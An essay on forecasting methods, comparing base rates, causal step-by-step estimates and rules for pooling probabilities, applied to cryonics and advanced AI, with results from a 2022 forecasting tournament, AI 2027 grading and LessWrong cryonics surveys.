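The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best test so far of how well people forecast AI a few years ahead. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They made predictions, tried to persuade each other, and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

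By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, problems from mathematics contests | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
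| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Language models improved faster than most people expected, which affected every row, so the four mistakes aren't independent.

The experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and not only because they knew more about AI. Climate experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines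 that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't beat extending the trend. This is good evidence for using trends over two or three years. It doesn't show whether reference classes work better than causal arguments, because participants could use any method they liked.

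Experts still seem too cautious about how fast AI's test scores will rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on a newer panel was substantially underestimating progress. In a survey the institute published in June 2026, the same panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median estimate of the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI had to outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's record on benchmarks is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but not a strong one, because systems can get much better at tests long before they can do all of those jobs.

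### How causal forecasts have done

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, recorded his reasons along with his forecasts so he could check both. In 2021, he paid professional forecasters to predict scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and they badly underestimated the first year's progress. On MATH, they predicted 12.7% and the best model scored 50.3%. In July 2022, he made his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle.

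For MATH, he had looked at the overall trend and listed specific things that could raise the score, such as larger models and more training on mathematics. He thought that together these could easily add 14 percentage points. The score rose by 18 points, to 69.6%, and most of the improvements on his list happened in some form. But he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, and that the new record might come from a model with less special training in mathematics than the old one. His reasoning was good but did not fully explain why he was right. These were also only two forecasts, made less than a year ahead with the help of trends.

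Causal forecasts made further ahead have often been too early. In 2001, the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It never built such a system. This is one of several failed forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* by Garfinkel, who acknowledges that he cherry-picked the examples. The institute had also called the date a guess that depended heavily on funding, and Yudkowsky has since disowned his writing from 2001 and earlier. Even so, the forecast missed badly, despite its 15-year range and the institute's plan to build the system itself.

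Another forecast got the hardware roughly right and the consequences wrong, at least on timing. When Hanson looked for a cause of the next growth mode, he cited predictions by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They expected computers to be able to replace most human labour once a desktop machine matched the brain's raw computing power, in about the mid-2020s. By some estimates of the brain's power, a good graphics card now matches it, but computers have not replaced most human labour. Computing power clearly mattered to the last decade's progress, but Moravec and Kurzweil's argument left out much of what else was needed.

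*AI 2027* is easier to score because it makes so many dated predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which the AI Futures Project published in February 2026, estimated that measurable progress had gone at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The project was grading its own work and chose how to combine the measures, but it still found that progress was slower than it had predicted. At 65% of the original pace, the 23 months from publication to the scenario's superhuman programmer in March 2027 would stretch to about 35, or early 2028. This simple adjustment assumes the rest of the scenario is right, and the later parts depend on AI speeding up research much more than it did in 2025.

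Progress on benchmarks has been faster than most experts expected and slower than in the best-known causal scenario. Forecasters who extended recent trends over a year or two have done well.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks is little help in deciding whom to believe about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

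Carlsmith's table helps explain why. Better test scores are mainly evidence for his first step, that people will be able to build very capable AI. If that step became certain and his other figures stayed the same, his total would rise only from 5% to 8%. A mathematics exam doesn't measure whether such systems can be made safe or whether people could stop the unsafe ones.

The economic forecasts are also unresolved. Hanson's next growth mode would be unmistakable if it came, since an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, but his predicted dates extend into the next century. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change over decades, so neither a few years of slow adoption nor fast progress on benchmarks can settle whether they are right.

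More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, both groups will have been badly wrong about AI again, but we still might not know whether AGI will transform the economy or cause a catastrophe.

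## Ways to combine the two methods

Someone forecasting a new technology often has both a base rate and a causal argument, and needs to combine them into one probability. Several procedures do this, and they can give very different answers from the same inputs.

### Starting from the base rate

Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, and the journalist Dan Gardner recommend taking the outside view first. Econlib's *outside first* (2015) quotes an example from their book *Superforecasting* about whether a family called the Renzettis owns a pet. Tetlock and Gardner start with the share of American households that own a pet, about 62%, and then adjust it for details about the family, which is where most people would start. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) applies the same method to the chance of a war between North and South Korea. The two countries had gone about 50 years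 without fighting, so the starting estimate is at most about 20% per decade.

The order in which forecasters use the two methods matters because people tend to stay close to the first number they think of. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that the best tournament forecasters usually asked for the base rate before they considered the particulars, but this correlation doesn't show that the order improved their forecasts.

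The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote the Econlib post, goes further and thinks most people would do better to ignore the news and use base rates alone. As far as he can recall, he has never lost a bet that he announced on his blog, but he chose his own bets, and they were about things with long historical records, such as unemployment and elections.

Tetlock and Gardner's advice still leaves open how far to move from the base rate.

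### Updating the prior odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The reference class gives the prior odds, which are 62:38 that the Renzettis have a pet. Suppose that 45% of households with pets have children, compared with 30% of households without pets (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio for having children is 45/30, or 1.5. If the Renzettis have children, the odds of a pet rise to 93:38, a probability of 71%. A survey could measure all the inputs.

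For cryonics, a forecaster has to guess the inputs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior odds are 1:1,000, from a class of promised ways to live much longer, and that the evidence about preserved brains is ten times as probable if cryonics will work as if it won't. The new odds are 10:1,000, or about 1%. Another forecaster, who prefers a class of speculative medical procedures, starts from 1:100 and ends at 10:100, or about 9%. The two agree about the biological evidence and differ only in their choice of class, so discussing the evidence further won't resolve their disagreement.

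A likelihood ratio of 10 is also high for this kind of evidence. Cryonics can fail for reasons unrelated to preservation, such as a bankrupt provider, so good experimental results are fairly likely even if nobody is ever revived. If q is the probability that preservation saves enough information, even conclusive proof that it does would multiply the chance of revival by only 1/q. Proof would double the estimate if q is Hanson's 50% for this step, and multiply it by about 11 if q is the 8.7% from his poll.

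### Counting the same thing twice

Suppose vitrification experiments convince a forecaster that cryonics belongs with medical procedures and not with elixirs of life, so they raise their odds from 1:1,000 to 1:100. If they then multiply those odds by 10 because of the same experiments, they count the experiments twice and get about 9% instead of about 1%.

Sceptics can also count the same evidence twice. They might put cryonics among failed promises because nobody has ever been revived, and then lower the odds again for the same reason. Choosing the reference class before studying the case helps avoid this. A forecaster who already knows the case can write down which facts influenced the choice and leave them out of the likelihood ratio.

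People can also count a prior twice when they combine forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both start from 1:100, and each has independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. Each reports odds of 1:10. Multiplying the two reports gives 1:100, as if neither had found any evidence at all. Both reports include the prior, so one copy of it has to come out:

1/10 × 1/10 × 100 = 1

The correct answer is 50%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the general formula, which assumes that the forecasters' evidence is independent both if the claim is true and if it is false. Two experiments on mouse brains by the same laboratory probably wouldn't meet this condition, because a flaw in its methods could affect both.

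### Pooling two finished estimates

A step-by-step estimate like Hanson's is already a probability, so it can't serve as a likelihood ratio. Forecasters often combine it with a base rate by *pooling* the two, which means taking some kind of weighted average.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the outside view gives cryonics a 0.1% chance and a causal argument gives it 10%. The forecaster gives the outside view a weight of 0.7 and the causal argument a weight of 0.3. The ordinary weighted average is

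0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 10% ≈ 3.1%

Another rule is the weighted geometric mean of the odds. The forecaster converts each probability to odds, raises the odds to the power of their weight, and multiplies:

(0.001/0.999)^0.7 × (0.1/0.9)^0.3 ≈ 0.0041

This is a probability of about 0.4%. Someone who would sign up for cryonics at any chance above 1% would sign up under one rule and not under the other. Changing the weights also matters:

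| Weight on the causal estimate | Weighted average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.16% |
| 0.3 | 3.1% | 0.41% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 7.0% | 2.6% |

The choice of rule matters much less for moderate probabilities. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives the example of a meteorologist whose hurricane models give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 70%. With equal weights, the average is 35% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 31%.

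The two rules give very different results when one estimate is close to zero. If the outside estimate for cryonics fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, the average would stay at about 3.0%, because nearly all of it comes from the causal estimate. The geometric mean would fall from 0.4% to 0.016%. Averaging therefore hides most of the difference between a long shot and a near-impossibility, but one very low guess can dominate the geometric mean.

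### When each rule is right

Tammet and colleagues show that a weighted average is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and each weight is the probability that its alternative applies. Here, weights of 70% and 30% would mean a 70% chance that the outside estimate is the right one to use and a 30% chance that the causal estimate is. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a similar case, in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and we have no idea which to trust. It recommends the average, 5.5%, over the geometric mean, which is about 3.2%.

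Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms, or *log-odds*. This makes sense if both estimates are noisy measurements of the same quantity. Tammet and colleagues also show that it gives exactly the right answer when two sources have independent evidence, the prior is 50%, and each source doubles its log-odds through overconfidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), citing a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues, reports that it typically does better than averaging the probabilities on real forecasts. But that study pooled many people's answers to questions about world politics. It didn't test pooling one base rate with one causal argument, and its questions weren't about events a century away.

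The arithmetic and geometric means also differ when new evidence arrives. Suppose an experiment has a likelihood ratio of 10 and both sides accept this figure. Updating both cryonics estimates gives 1% and 53%, and their arithmetic mean with the old weights is 16%. Averaging first and updating afterwards gives 24%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 4% in either order.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes this as an inconsistency in averaging. It disappears if we treat each weight as the probability that the estimate is right, because the experiment should then change the weights too. A favorable result is more likely if the 10% estimate is right, so that estimate's weight should rise from 0.3 to about 0.45. The average is then 24% whether we average before or after updating.

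The geometric mean has a different inconsistency. Suppose a patient could be revived by either repair or emulation, but not both. Pooling the estimates for each route and then adding the results gives a different total from pooling the estimates for revival as a whole. Averaging avoids this problem, but no formula avoids both inconsistencies.

Neither pooling rule fits the cryonics example perfectly. The causal estimate usually includes some knowledge of how similar projects have failed, so it isn't a separate measurement from the outside estimate. Both estimates could also be wrong, so they aren't strict alternatives. Bayes' rule is better when the causal evidence can be separated from the prior, because the forecaster has to state that evidence. Otherwise, reporting the results of both pooling rules is more honest than picking one.

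### Using several reference classes

Muehlhauser's 2013 post *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several reference classes, weighting them by relevance, and then using any causal knowledge to adjust the result. To choose a restaurant in an unfamiliar city, he would combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and his usual enjoyment of Asian food. If he had just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, he would expect to enjoy the meal less, whatever the reviews said. He also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there is more than one.

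Muehlhauser thinks causal knowledge can sometimes overrule a long record. His example is the speed of individual computer processors, which rose for decades and then levelled off around 2004 because smaller transistors leaked too much current. A commenter suspected that the example relied on hindsight, so a researcher working for Muehlhauser looked into the history. Engineers had understood the leakage for years, and industry reports warned that chips might reach a limit between 2003 and 2005. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that they would, and the industry's projections for processor speed stayed far too optimistic until 2007. Engineers who knew the mechanism had good reason to doubt the trend, but they couldn't tell from it whether someone would find a way around the problem.

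The comments also mention a study by Monteith and colleagues (2011) on combining statistical models. The standard Bayesian method assumes that exactly one of the models is correct, and it often does worse than cruder methods. The researchers instead gave weights to combinations of models, which worked better than the other methods they tested. This supports Muehlhauser's general approach, but the researchers had plenty of data for learning the weights.

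Applying the approach to AI is harder. One commenter wanted to give Hanson's growth modes three-quarters of the weight in a forecast and current trends the other quarter, but admitted they didn't know how to do this in practice. Another suggested choosing the reference classes before formulating the question to make the choice less arbitrary, much as one might choose ten experts before knowing what to ask them.

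### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is more concerned with decisions than with probabilities. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) contrasts two styles of reasoning. In *sequence thinking*, a person puts their best guesses into a single model and accepts whatever follows. Karnofsky's example is Hanson's ten-step cryonics estimate. In *cluster thinking*, a person considers the decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of each according to how uncertain it is.

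He illustrates the difference with a charity that vaccinates children and another that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker might cut the estimate of the space charity's value by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% to account for different doubts. That divides the estimate by 8,000, but the space charity can still rank higher if the original number was large enough. A cluster thinker would count the estimate as one uncertain point in the space charity's favour, and would give it no more weight if it put the charity at 100,000 times better than if it put it at ten times better.

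Karnofsky worries that one bad step can ruin an estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of many steps. If one of Hanson's 80% steps really had a chance of 1 in 100,000, the total would fall from 6.7% to less than one in a million. He thinks missing steps and overestimated probabilities usually make such estimates too high. Yudkowsky, who describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", thinks they are usually too low. Both kinds of error are possible, so we can't tell from the number of steps whether to adjust an estimate up or down.

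Karnofsky's case for cluster thinking rests mostly on argument. He notes that successful prediction systems combine several models, but this doesn't show that his way of limiting uncertain arguments works better than other ways. Cluster thinking doesn't produce a probability of revival, and Karnofsky says it can lead to a decision without settling what to believe. He still wants people to do more sequence thinking because it makes assumptions visible and generates unconventional ideas. He admits that he dismissed some arguments, including one for worrying about global catastrophic risks, before he realised how thoroughly people had researched them.

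### Do the weights just reflect what people want to believe?

Kokotajlo, in *Taboo “Outside View”*, objects to averaging an outside estimate and an inside estimate with weights chosen by intuition. He says this isn't Tetlock's advice or the lesson of the forecasting tournaments. With estimates of 0.1% and 10%, someone who chooses the weights freely can get any answer in between, and the arithmetic makes that answer look more objective than it is.

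One way to give the weights a meaning is to ask how wrong each estimate is likely to be. On GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky argues that the weight of an explicit estimate should depend on its room for error and on how widely results usually vary. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve in log-odds, the best weight for the causal estimate is

A² / (A² + B²)

where A is the typical error of the outside estimate and B is that of the causal estimate, both in log-odds. A weight of 0.3 would be right if the outside odds were typically off by a factor of 5 and the causal odds by a factor of about 12. This is Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula again, with 0.3 as ρ. An editor can find ρ from the sales of past books, but nobody has a record of past cryonics forecasts and outcomes. Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) notes that Karnofsky himself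 saw serious difficulties in making such adjustments formally.

With the formula, people can at least discuss how large a method's errors are instead of how much they trust it. Forecasters can also write down their weights before calculating the answer and show how it changes under other reasonable weights.

### What should affect the weights

A long list of similar cases makes a base rate more reliable. A forecaster can check whether a list is long enough by working out how much one more case would change the estimate. After ten failures, a single success raises the Laplace's rule estimate from 8% to 15%. In a class with 20 successes out of 200, one more success would hardly change the estimate. Studies by Lovallo and colleagues (on investments) and Green and Armstrong (on conflicts) give this criterion some empirical support. Whether a case is similar enough is still largely a matter of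 opinion.

A causal estimate deserves more weight if people have tested its mechanism in situations where it could have failed. Wind-tunnel results were good evidence about aeroplane wings, and experiments on slices of mouse tissue are evidence about vitrification, though not about whether a cryonics provider will keep operating. The main support for this criterion is the success of engineering and some hand-picked historical examples, since nobody seems to have built the data set Hanson wanted.

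Longer chains leave more room for error. If each of ten steps is typically off by a factor of 1.5, the total is typically off by a factor of about 3.6 when the errors are independent, and about 58 when they all go in the same direction. This is only arithmetic, and it applies much more to guesses than to measured rates. The fault-tree experiments don't show whether shorter chains give more accurate estimates, and someone who guesses the total directly may have assumed the same steps without listing them.

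Feedback has better empirical support, including the record of weather forecasters. But the feedback has to be on the same kind of question as the forecast, which is why scores on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions helped so little in judging forecasts of extinction.

The arguer's incentives may matter too. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson suggests that people like causal arguments partly because such arguments let them show off what they know, but he doesn't measure this. Like Flyvbjerg's planners, a cryonics provider has an obvious reason to be optimistic, while a scientist who fears for their reputation may have a reason to be dismissive. A motive doesn't show how far to move the estimate, as a record of past errors can, so it is better used as a reason to check the arguer's figures, for example by asking a provider how many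 members it failed to preserve in time.

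## Whether forecasters treat cryonics and AI consistently

Someone who gives cryonics a 1% chance and advanced AI a 95% chance can be consistent. Consistent forecasters use the same rule to choose a method for each question, but the rule may lead them to different methods and very different odds. For example, a forecaster might use a base rate whenever there are at least 20 similar cases with known outcomes, and otherwise trust a causal argument only as far as people have tested its parts. Rejecting cryonics for lack of successful precedents while accepting an equally untested argument about AI would be a double standard.

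### Taw and Yudkowsky

In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, taw forecast cryonics and AI from past cases and concluded that both have almost no chance. Taw defended using the outside view by default, saying that nobody has shown causal arguments to be free of systematic bias. Another commenter replied that a good track record on similar problems could show this.

Taw used one method for both technologies but never stated a rule for choosing the past cases. The problem came up when taw said the fall of the Soviet Union had looked inevitable only afterwards. According to taw, the only people who had predicted it were those who predicted such things every year, and taw ignored them as background noise. A user called MatthewB replied that everyone he knew in the intelligence community in the late 1980s had given the Soviet Union ten years at most. Hanson asked whether anyone had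 documented this. MatthewB later reported many anecdotes but only two firm predictions, one of them made partly after the fact.

MatthewB's search mostly supports taw. But another user, Michael Vassar, asked how taw found the relevant reference classes and decided whose predictions were noise. The same question applies to taw's classes for cryonics and the singularity. Someone who chooses which cases to ignore can use the same method every time and still get almost any base rate.

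Yudkowsky relies on causal arguments for both cryonics and AI, and he has defended this approach in general terms. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, he recounts how Enrico Fermi called it a "remote possibility" that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. When Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Yudkowsky argues that Fermi had no physical reason to go so low, because known physics pointed towards a chain reaction and only an undiscovered fact could have prevented one. He makes the same argument about molecular nanotechnology, which many supporters of cryonics expect doctors to use to repair patients.

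This overstates what physicists knew at the time. Nobody had yet measured how many neutrons uranium gives off when it splits, so physicists would have learned a new fact either way. We also can't use physics to predict whether a cryonics provider will go bankrupt or an AI company will run out of money, so accepting the physical argument settles only part of either forecast.

Yudkowsky also rejects any rule of reasoning that would make people ignore a real threat to the planet. This is a good reason to investigate claims about dangerous AI, but it doesn't make those claims more probable, and it is irrelevant to whether cryonics works. He is consistent about step-by-step estimates too. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he wrote that he had never used them, and his complaint about Kaufman's cryonics estimate is much the same as Soares's complaint about Carlsmith's AI estimate.

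### Hanson's mixture of methods

Hanson has used different methods for the two questions since at least 2001. *Fourteen Wild Ideas* (Hanson 2001) lists claims that most people would find obviously unlikely. He thought at least a third of them were probably true, but he didn't say which. His argument for cryonics is causal: freezing seems to preserve the types of neurons and their connections, so by 2100 someone should be able to scan a frozen brain and run a simulation of it. For economic growth, he used his growth modes to argue that if a faster mode is coming, it should arrive by 2100.

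The same list has a causal argument about AI. Hanson thought researchers had run out of major new designs, and that computers mainly lacked common sense, such as knowing that things tend to fall when bumped. One group had been writing down such facts for 15 years, and he suggested another century of this might be enough. Today's language models picked up a lot of common sense much sooner, mostly by training on huge amounts of text. So Hanson has used both methods for AI but only causal arguments for his cryonics estimates.

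He has defended parts of this. In 2009 he argued that research on estimating the components of a broad event didn't apply to a chain of conditional steps. In *Cryonics Chances*, he broke the question into steps to find out which doubts were putting customers off and which would be easiest to reduce. This is a good reason to poll people about each step, but it doesn't explain why he never checked his own 4% estimate against past cases, as he urged Yudkowsky to do for AI in 2005. He suggested then counting supposedly unprecedented events that people had predicted, and that count would cover cryonics just as well.

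His forecasts also need to be consistent with each other. In 2001 he expected any new growth mode to begin by 2100, but in 2024 he thought that a falling population would probably slow innovation for several centuries. He may have changed his mind about growth. Anyone who considers both outcomes possible should include both in a cryonics estimate, because a patient's chance of lasting until revival depends heavily on the length of the wait. With a 1% yearly risk of loss, a patient has a 47% chance of lasting 75 years and a 5% chance of lasting 300.

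The commenter whpearson, who had classed both technologies as technical projects on poorly understood systems, compared them more directly by looking for differences. He defined cryonics as reviving people frozen with methods available within the next 50 years, and human-level AI as general intelligence running on ordinary silicon chips. One difference he found was that humans already show that general intelligence is possible. But he thought AI might be unusually hard because researchers have to understand understanding itself.

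This is a good way to be consistent, because anyone who disagrees can point to a particular adjustment. The starting class was still vague, and another user asked whether most projects this broad never succeed, however much effort people put into them. whpearson answered only that he meant success before humanity goes extinct.

### Which differences justify different treatment

Cryonics and AI differ on most of the things that should affect how much weight each method gets:

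| | Cryonics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trend data | None for revival | Frequent scores on many tests |
| Tested components | Structure of whole animal brains, some function in mouse tissue | Complete systems that already do many mental tasks |
| Feedback | Researchers can inspect tissue but can't test revival | Developers can test each new model |
| Investment | Small, mostly from donors | Very large, mostly from companies |
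| Number of steps | 8 in Hanson's latest estimate, 24 in Kaufman's | 6 in Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe |
| Time until we know | Decades or centuries | Months for test scores, decades for some effects |

The trend data justify using different methods for some questions. A forecaster can extend a graph of AI test scores by a year and soon find out whether the forecast was right. Nobody can do this for revival, because every point on the graph would be zero. But the test scores don't show whether AI will seize power or make the economy double every month. For those questions, forecasters rely on guessed probabilities for a series of steps or on a few loose analogies, much as they do for cryonics. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5% as a serious estimate can't dismiss Hanson's 4% just because he guessed the probabilities of most of the steps.

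The evidence from tested components also favours AI. Existing AI systems already do part of what advanced AI would do, whereas a slice of mouse brain that strengthens its connections is a long way from a revived patient. Cryonics does have some partial examples, such as the human embryos that clinics routinely freeze and revive, but embryos have no memories to preserve.

Investment should mostly affect the expected date. If physics permits two technologies and companies spend heavily on only one, that one will probably arrive first. For cryonics, a late date also lowers the chance of success because the patients have to stay in storage longer. According to *Cryonics Chances*, cryonics research is large for such a tiny industry but still small, and most of it goes into preserving more information. Far less goes into making organisations last, the step Hanson's poll respondents rated least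 likely to succeed.

Forecasts about AI and cryonics differ in their number of steps partly because they answer different questions. People usually ask whether anyone will ever build AI, but with cryonics they ask whether a particular patient will live again, which can fail to happen even if the technology works. It would be fairer to ask whether anyone now in storage will ever be revived.

Hanson's figures give some idea of how much this matters. His first six steps give a particular patient a 4.4% chance of revival. With about 500 people in storage, at least one of them very probably had a prompt and competent preservation, so we can leave out the first two steps. If three providers each had an independent 15% chance of keeping patients long enough, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. Multiplying this by Hanson's other three figures gives

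0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.39 ≈ 14%

A war or a ban could affect all the providers, so their fates aren't independent and 14% is probably too high on these assumptions. Even so, changing the question could triple the estimate without any new evidence about cryonics.

Other common reasons for treating cryonics and AI differently are weak. Both technologies sound like science fiction, both attract people who badly want them to work, and neither has a successful precedent. Few people have signed up for cryonics, but few people expected language models to improve as fast as they did. A long wait for the answer is a reason to be less sure of any estimate, but it doesn't justify choosing the one closest to zero.

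### What LessWrong members believed and did

LessWrong's surveys show how much people who know the arguments for cryonics disagree about it. *LessWrong and cryonics* combines the 2009 and 2011–2014 surveys, leaving out people who said they had answered an earlier one. Of the 3,920 responses, 565 gave no probability that cryonics would work. The median of the rest was 10% and the mean was 21%. A quarter of the answers were 1% or lower, and a quarter were 30% or higher.

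A user called Yvain noticed something odd in these surveys. In 2013 he compared newcomers, who had been in the community for less than six months and had no karma (the points that users get when others vote for their posts), with experienced members, who had been there for over two years and had more than 1,000 points:

| | Newcomers | Experienced members |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of revival | 21% | 15% |
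| Signed up for cryonics | 0% | 13% |
| Rejected signing up | 48% | 25% |

The gap in probability fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but Yvain had found the same pattern in 2012. He suggested that experienced members were more willing to take a bet with poor odds if the prize was large enough. On this explanation, a person signs up when

probability of revival × value of revival > cost

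One commenter on *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* reasoned this way. He estimated about a 5% chance of revival from four steps and signed up for $20 a month, but at ten times the price he would have waited until he was much richer. Over 40 years, $20 a month adds up to $9,600. Ignoring interest, that is worth paying at 5% if he values revival at more than $192,000. At 15% the threshold would be $64,000, and at 21% about $46,000. People probably differ by much more than that in how much they value a second life, so it is quite possible that the more sceptical group would sign up more often.

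The averages can be misleading, though, because the experienced members who signed up may not be the ones who doubted cryonics would work. Another user, Mitchell Porter, pointed this out and compared experienced members who had signed up with those who hadn't. The signed-up members gave an average of 26%, which was higher than the newcomers' average, while the others gave 12%. In a different breakdown of the same survey, the median was only 1% among experienced members who didn't want to sign up and 25% among those who wanted to but hadn't.

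Confidence seems to matter, although only about 17 experienced members had signed up, too few for a precise average. Among everyone in the combined data who answered the relevant questions, the correlation between probability and interest in signing up was 0.27. The correlation between karma and interest was 0.06, and between karma and probability it was −0.04. The last figure is close to zero, so the surveys give little reason to think experience on LessWrong makes people more sceptical of cryonics.

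Simpler explanations could also account for the newcomers' lack of sign-ups. They had been in the community for 1.3 months on average, which left little time to arrange life insurance and sign contracts, and they may have been younger and poorer. Long-standing members had also spent years in a group that encourages cryonics. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* describes Yudkowsky and Hanson as founders of the community who publicly advocate cryonics.

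Outside LessWrong, belief and action differ even more. About 30% of Hanson's online followers and 10% of his undergraduates told him that cryonics made sense for them, yet only about 4,000 people in the world have signed up. A reader in Britain replied that he had tried to sign up for months but gave up because of the paperwork and the difficulty of getting suitable insurance. We can't infer what people believe about cryonics only from whether they buy it.

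These results cover only cryonics, so they don't show whether the respondents judged AI by the same rule. To test that, someone would have to ask the same people to forecast both cryonics and AI and to give their reasons. The 2013 question was also conditional on no global catastrophe happening first, which excluded one of the main ways AI could affect the answer.

### How the odds of revival depend on AI

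AI affects nearly every step after preservation. A very capable AI might work out how to scan or repair a brain within years, so patients wouldn't have to stay in storage for centuries. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone who maintains the storage tanks. So anyone who has made a forecast for AI has already made part of a forecast for cryonics.

Suppose a patient is already in storage, and consider three possible futures. All the figures in this table are invented:

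| Future | Enough information saved | Storage lasts | Someone revives the patient | Chance of revival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI comes soon and goes well | 50% | 80% | 75% | 30% |
| No powerful AI for centuries | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| AI destroys civilisation | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To get an overall chance, a forecaster multiplies the chance of revival in each future by the probability of that future, and adds the results. Three people who agree on everything in the first table could still disagree about AI:

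| Forecaster | AI goes well | No powerful AI | Catastrophe | Overall chance of revival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects little from AI | 10% | 85% | 5% | 7% |
| Expects AI soon and is hopeful | 60% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Expects AI soon and is afraid | 15% | 5% | 80% | 5% |

The hopeful forecaster's estimate is about four times the fearful one's, even though they agree completely about the brain. With these figures, the early arrival of AI improves the patient's chances as long as it has more than a one in six chance of going well, since one-sixth of 30% is 5%, the patient's chance without it.

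Someone who expects AI to cure ageing within 20 years, but says cryonics will fail because revival technology is centuries away, is using inconsistent forecasts of technical progress. They could still consistently reject cryonics if they think that freezing destroys memories, or that a restored brain would be a copy and not the same person.

### Does the risk from AI make cryonics a worse bet?

LessWrong users have argued about this since AI began to look closer. *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, a 2025 discussion, asks whether people were still recommending cryonics out of habit. In 2010 Yudkowsky called parents lousy if they could afford to sign their children up for cryonics and didn't. He later became much more pessimistic about AI and, according to the post, quieter about cryonics. The post's author thought that short AI timelines and a high risk of catastrophe made cryonics less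 attractive, and expected more people to have publicly changed their minds.

One respondent pointed out that a high risk of catastrophe lowers the chance of revival, but short timelines raise it by reducing the number of years an organisation has to look after the patient. The author answered that rapid change could also make society less stable, but agreed that short timelines might be good news for someone dying tomorrow.

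Healthy people also have to consider whether they will need cryonics at all. One commenter wrote a program to estimate the costs and benefits of signing up, assuming a 5% chance of revival. When he added the assumption that from 2030 medicine would extend people's lives faster than they aged, signing up became a bad deal at every age, because most people would live until 2030 anyway and then not need cryonics. But he left the chance of revival at 5%. Raising it to allow for what powerful AI might be able to do would have made signing up look better.

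If medicine soon made cryonics unnecessary, someone who had bought a lifetime arrangement in advance would have wasted most of the money. Someone paying for it through yearly life insurance could cancel the policy, and would have paid little while young because they were unlikely to die. For people who pay yearly, an early cure for ageing would therefore reduce much of the cost of cryonics as well as the benefit.

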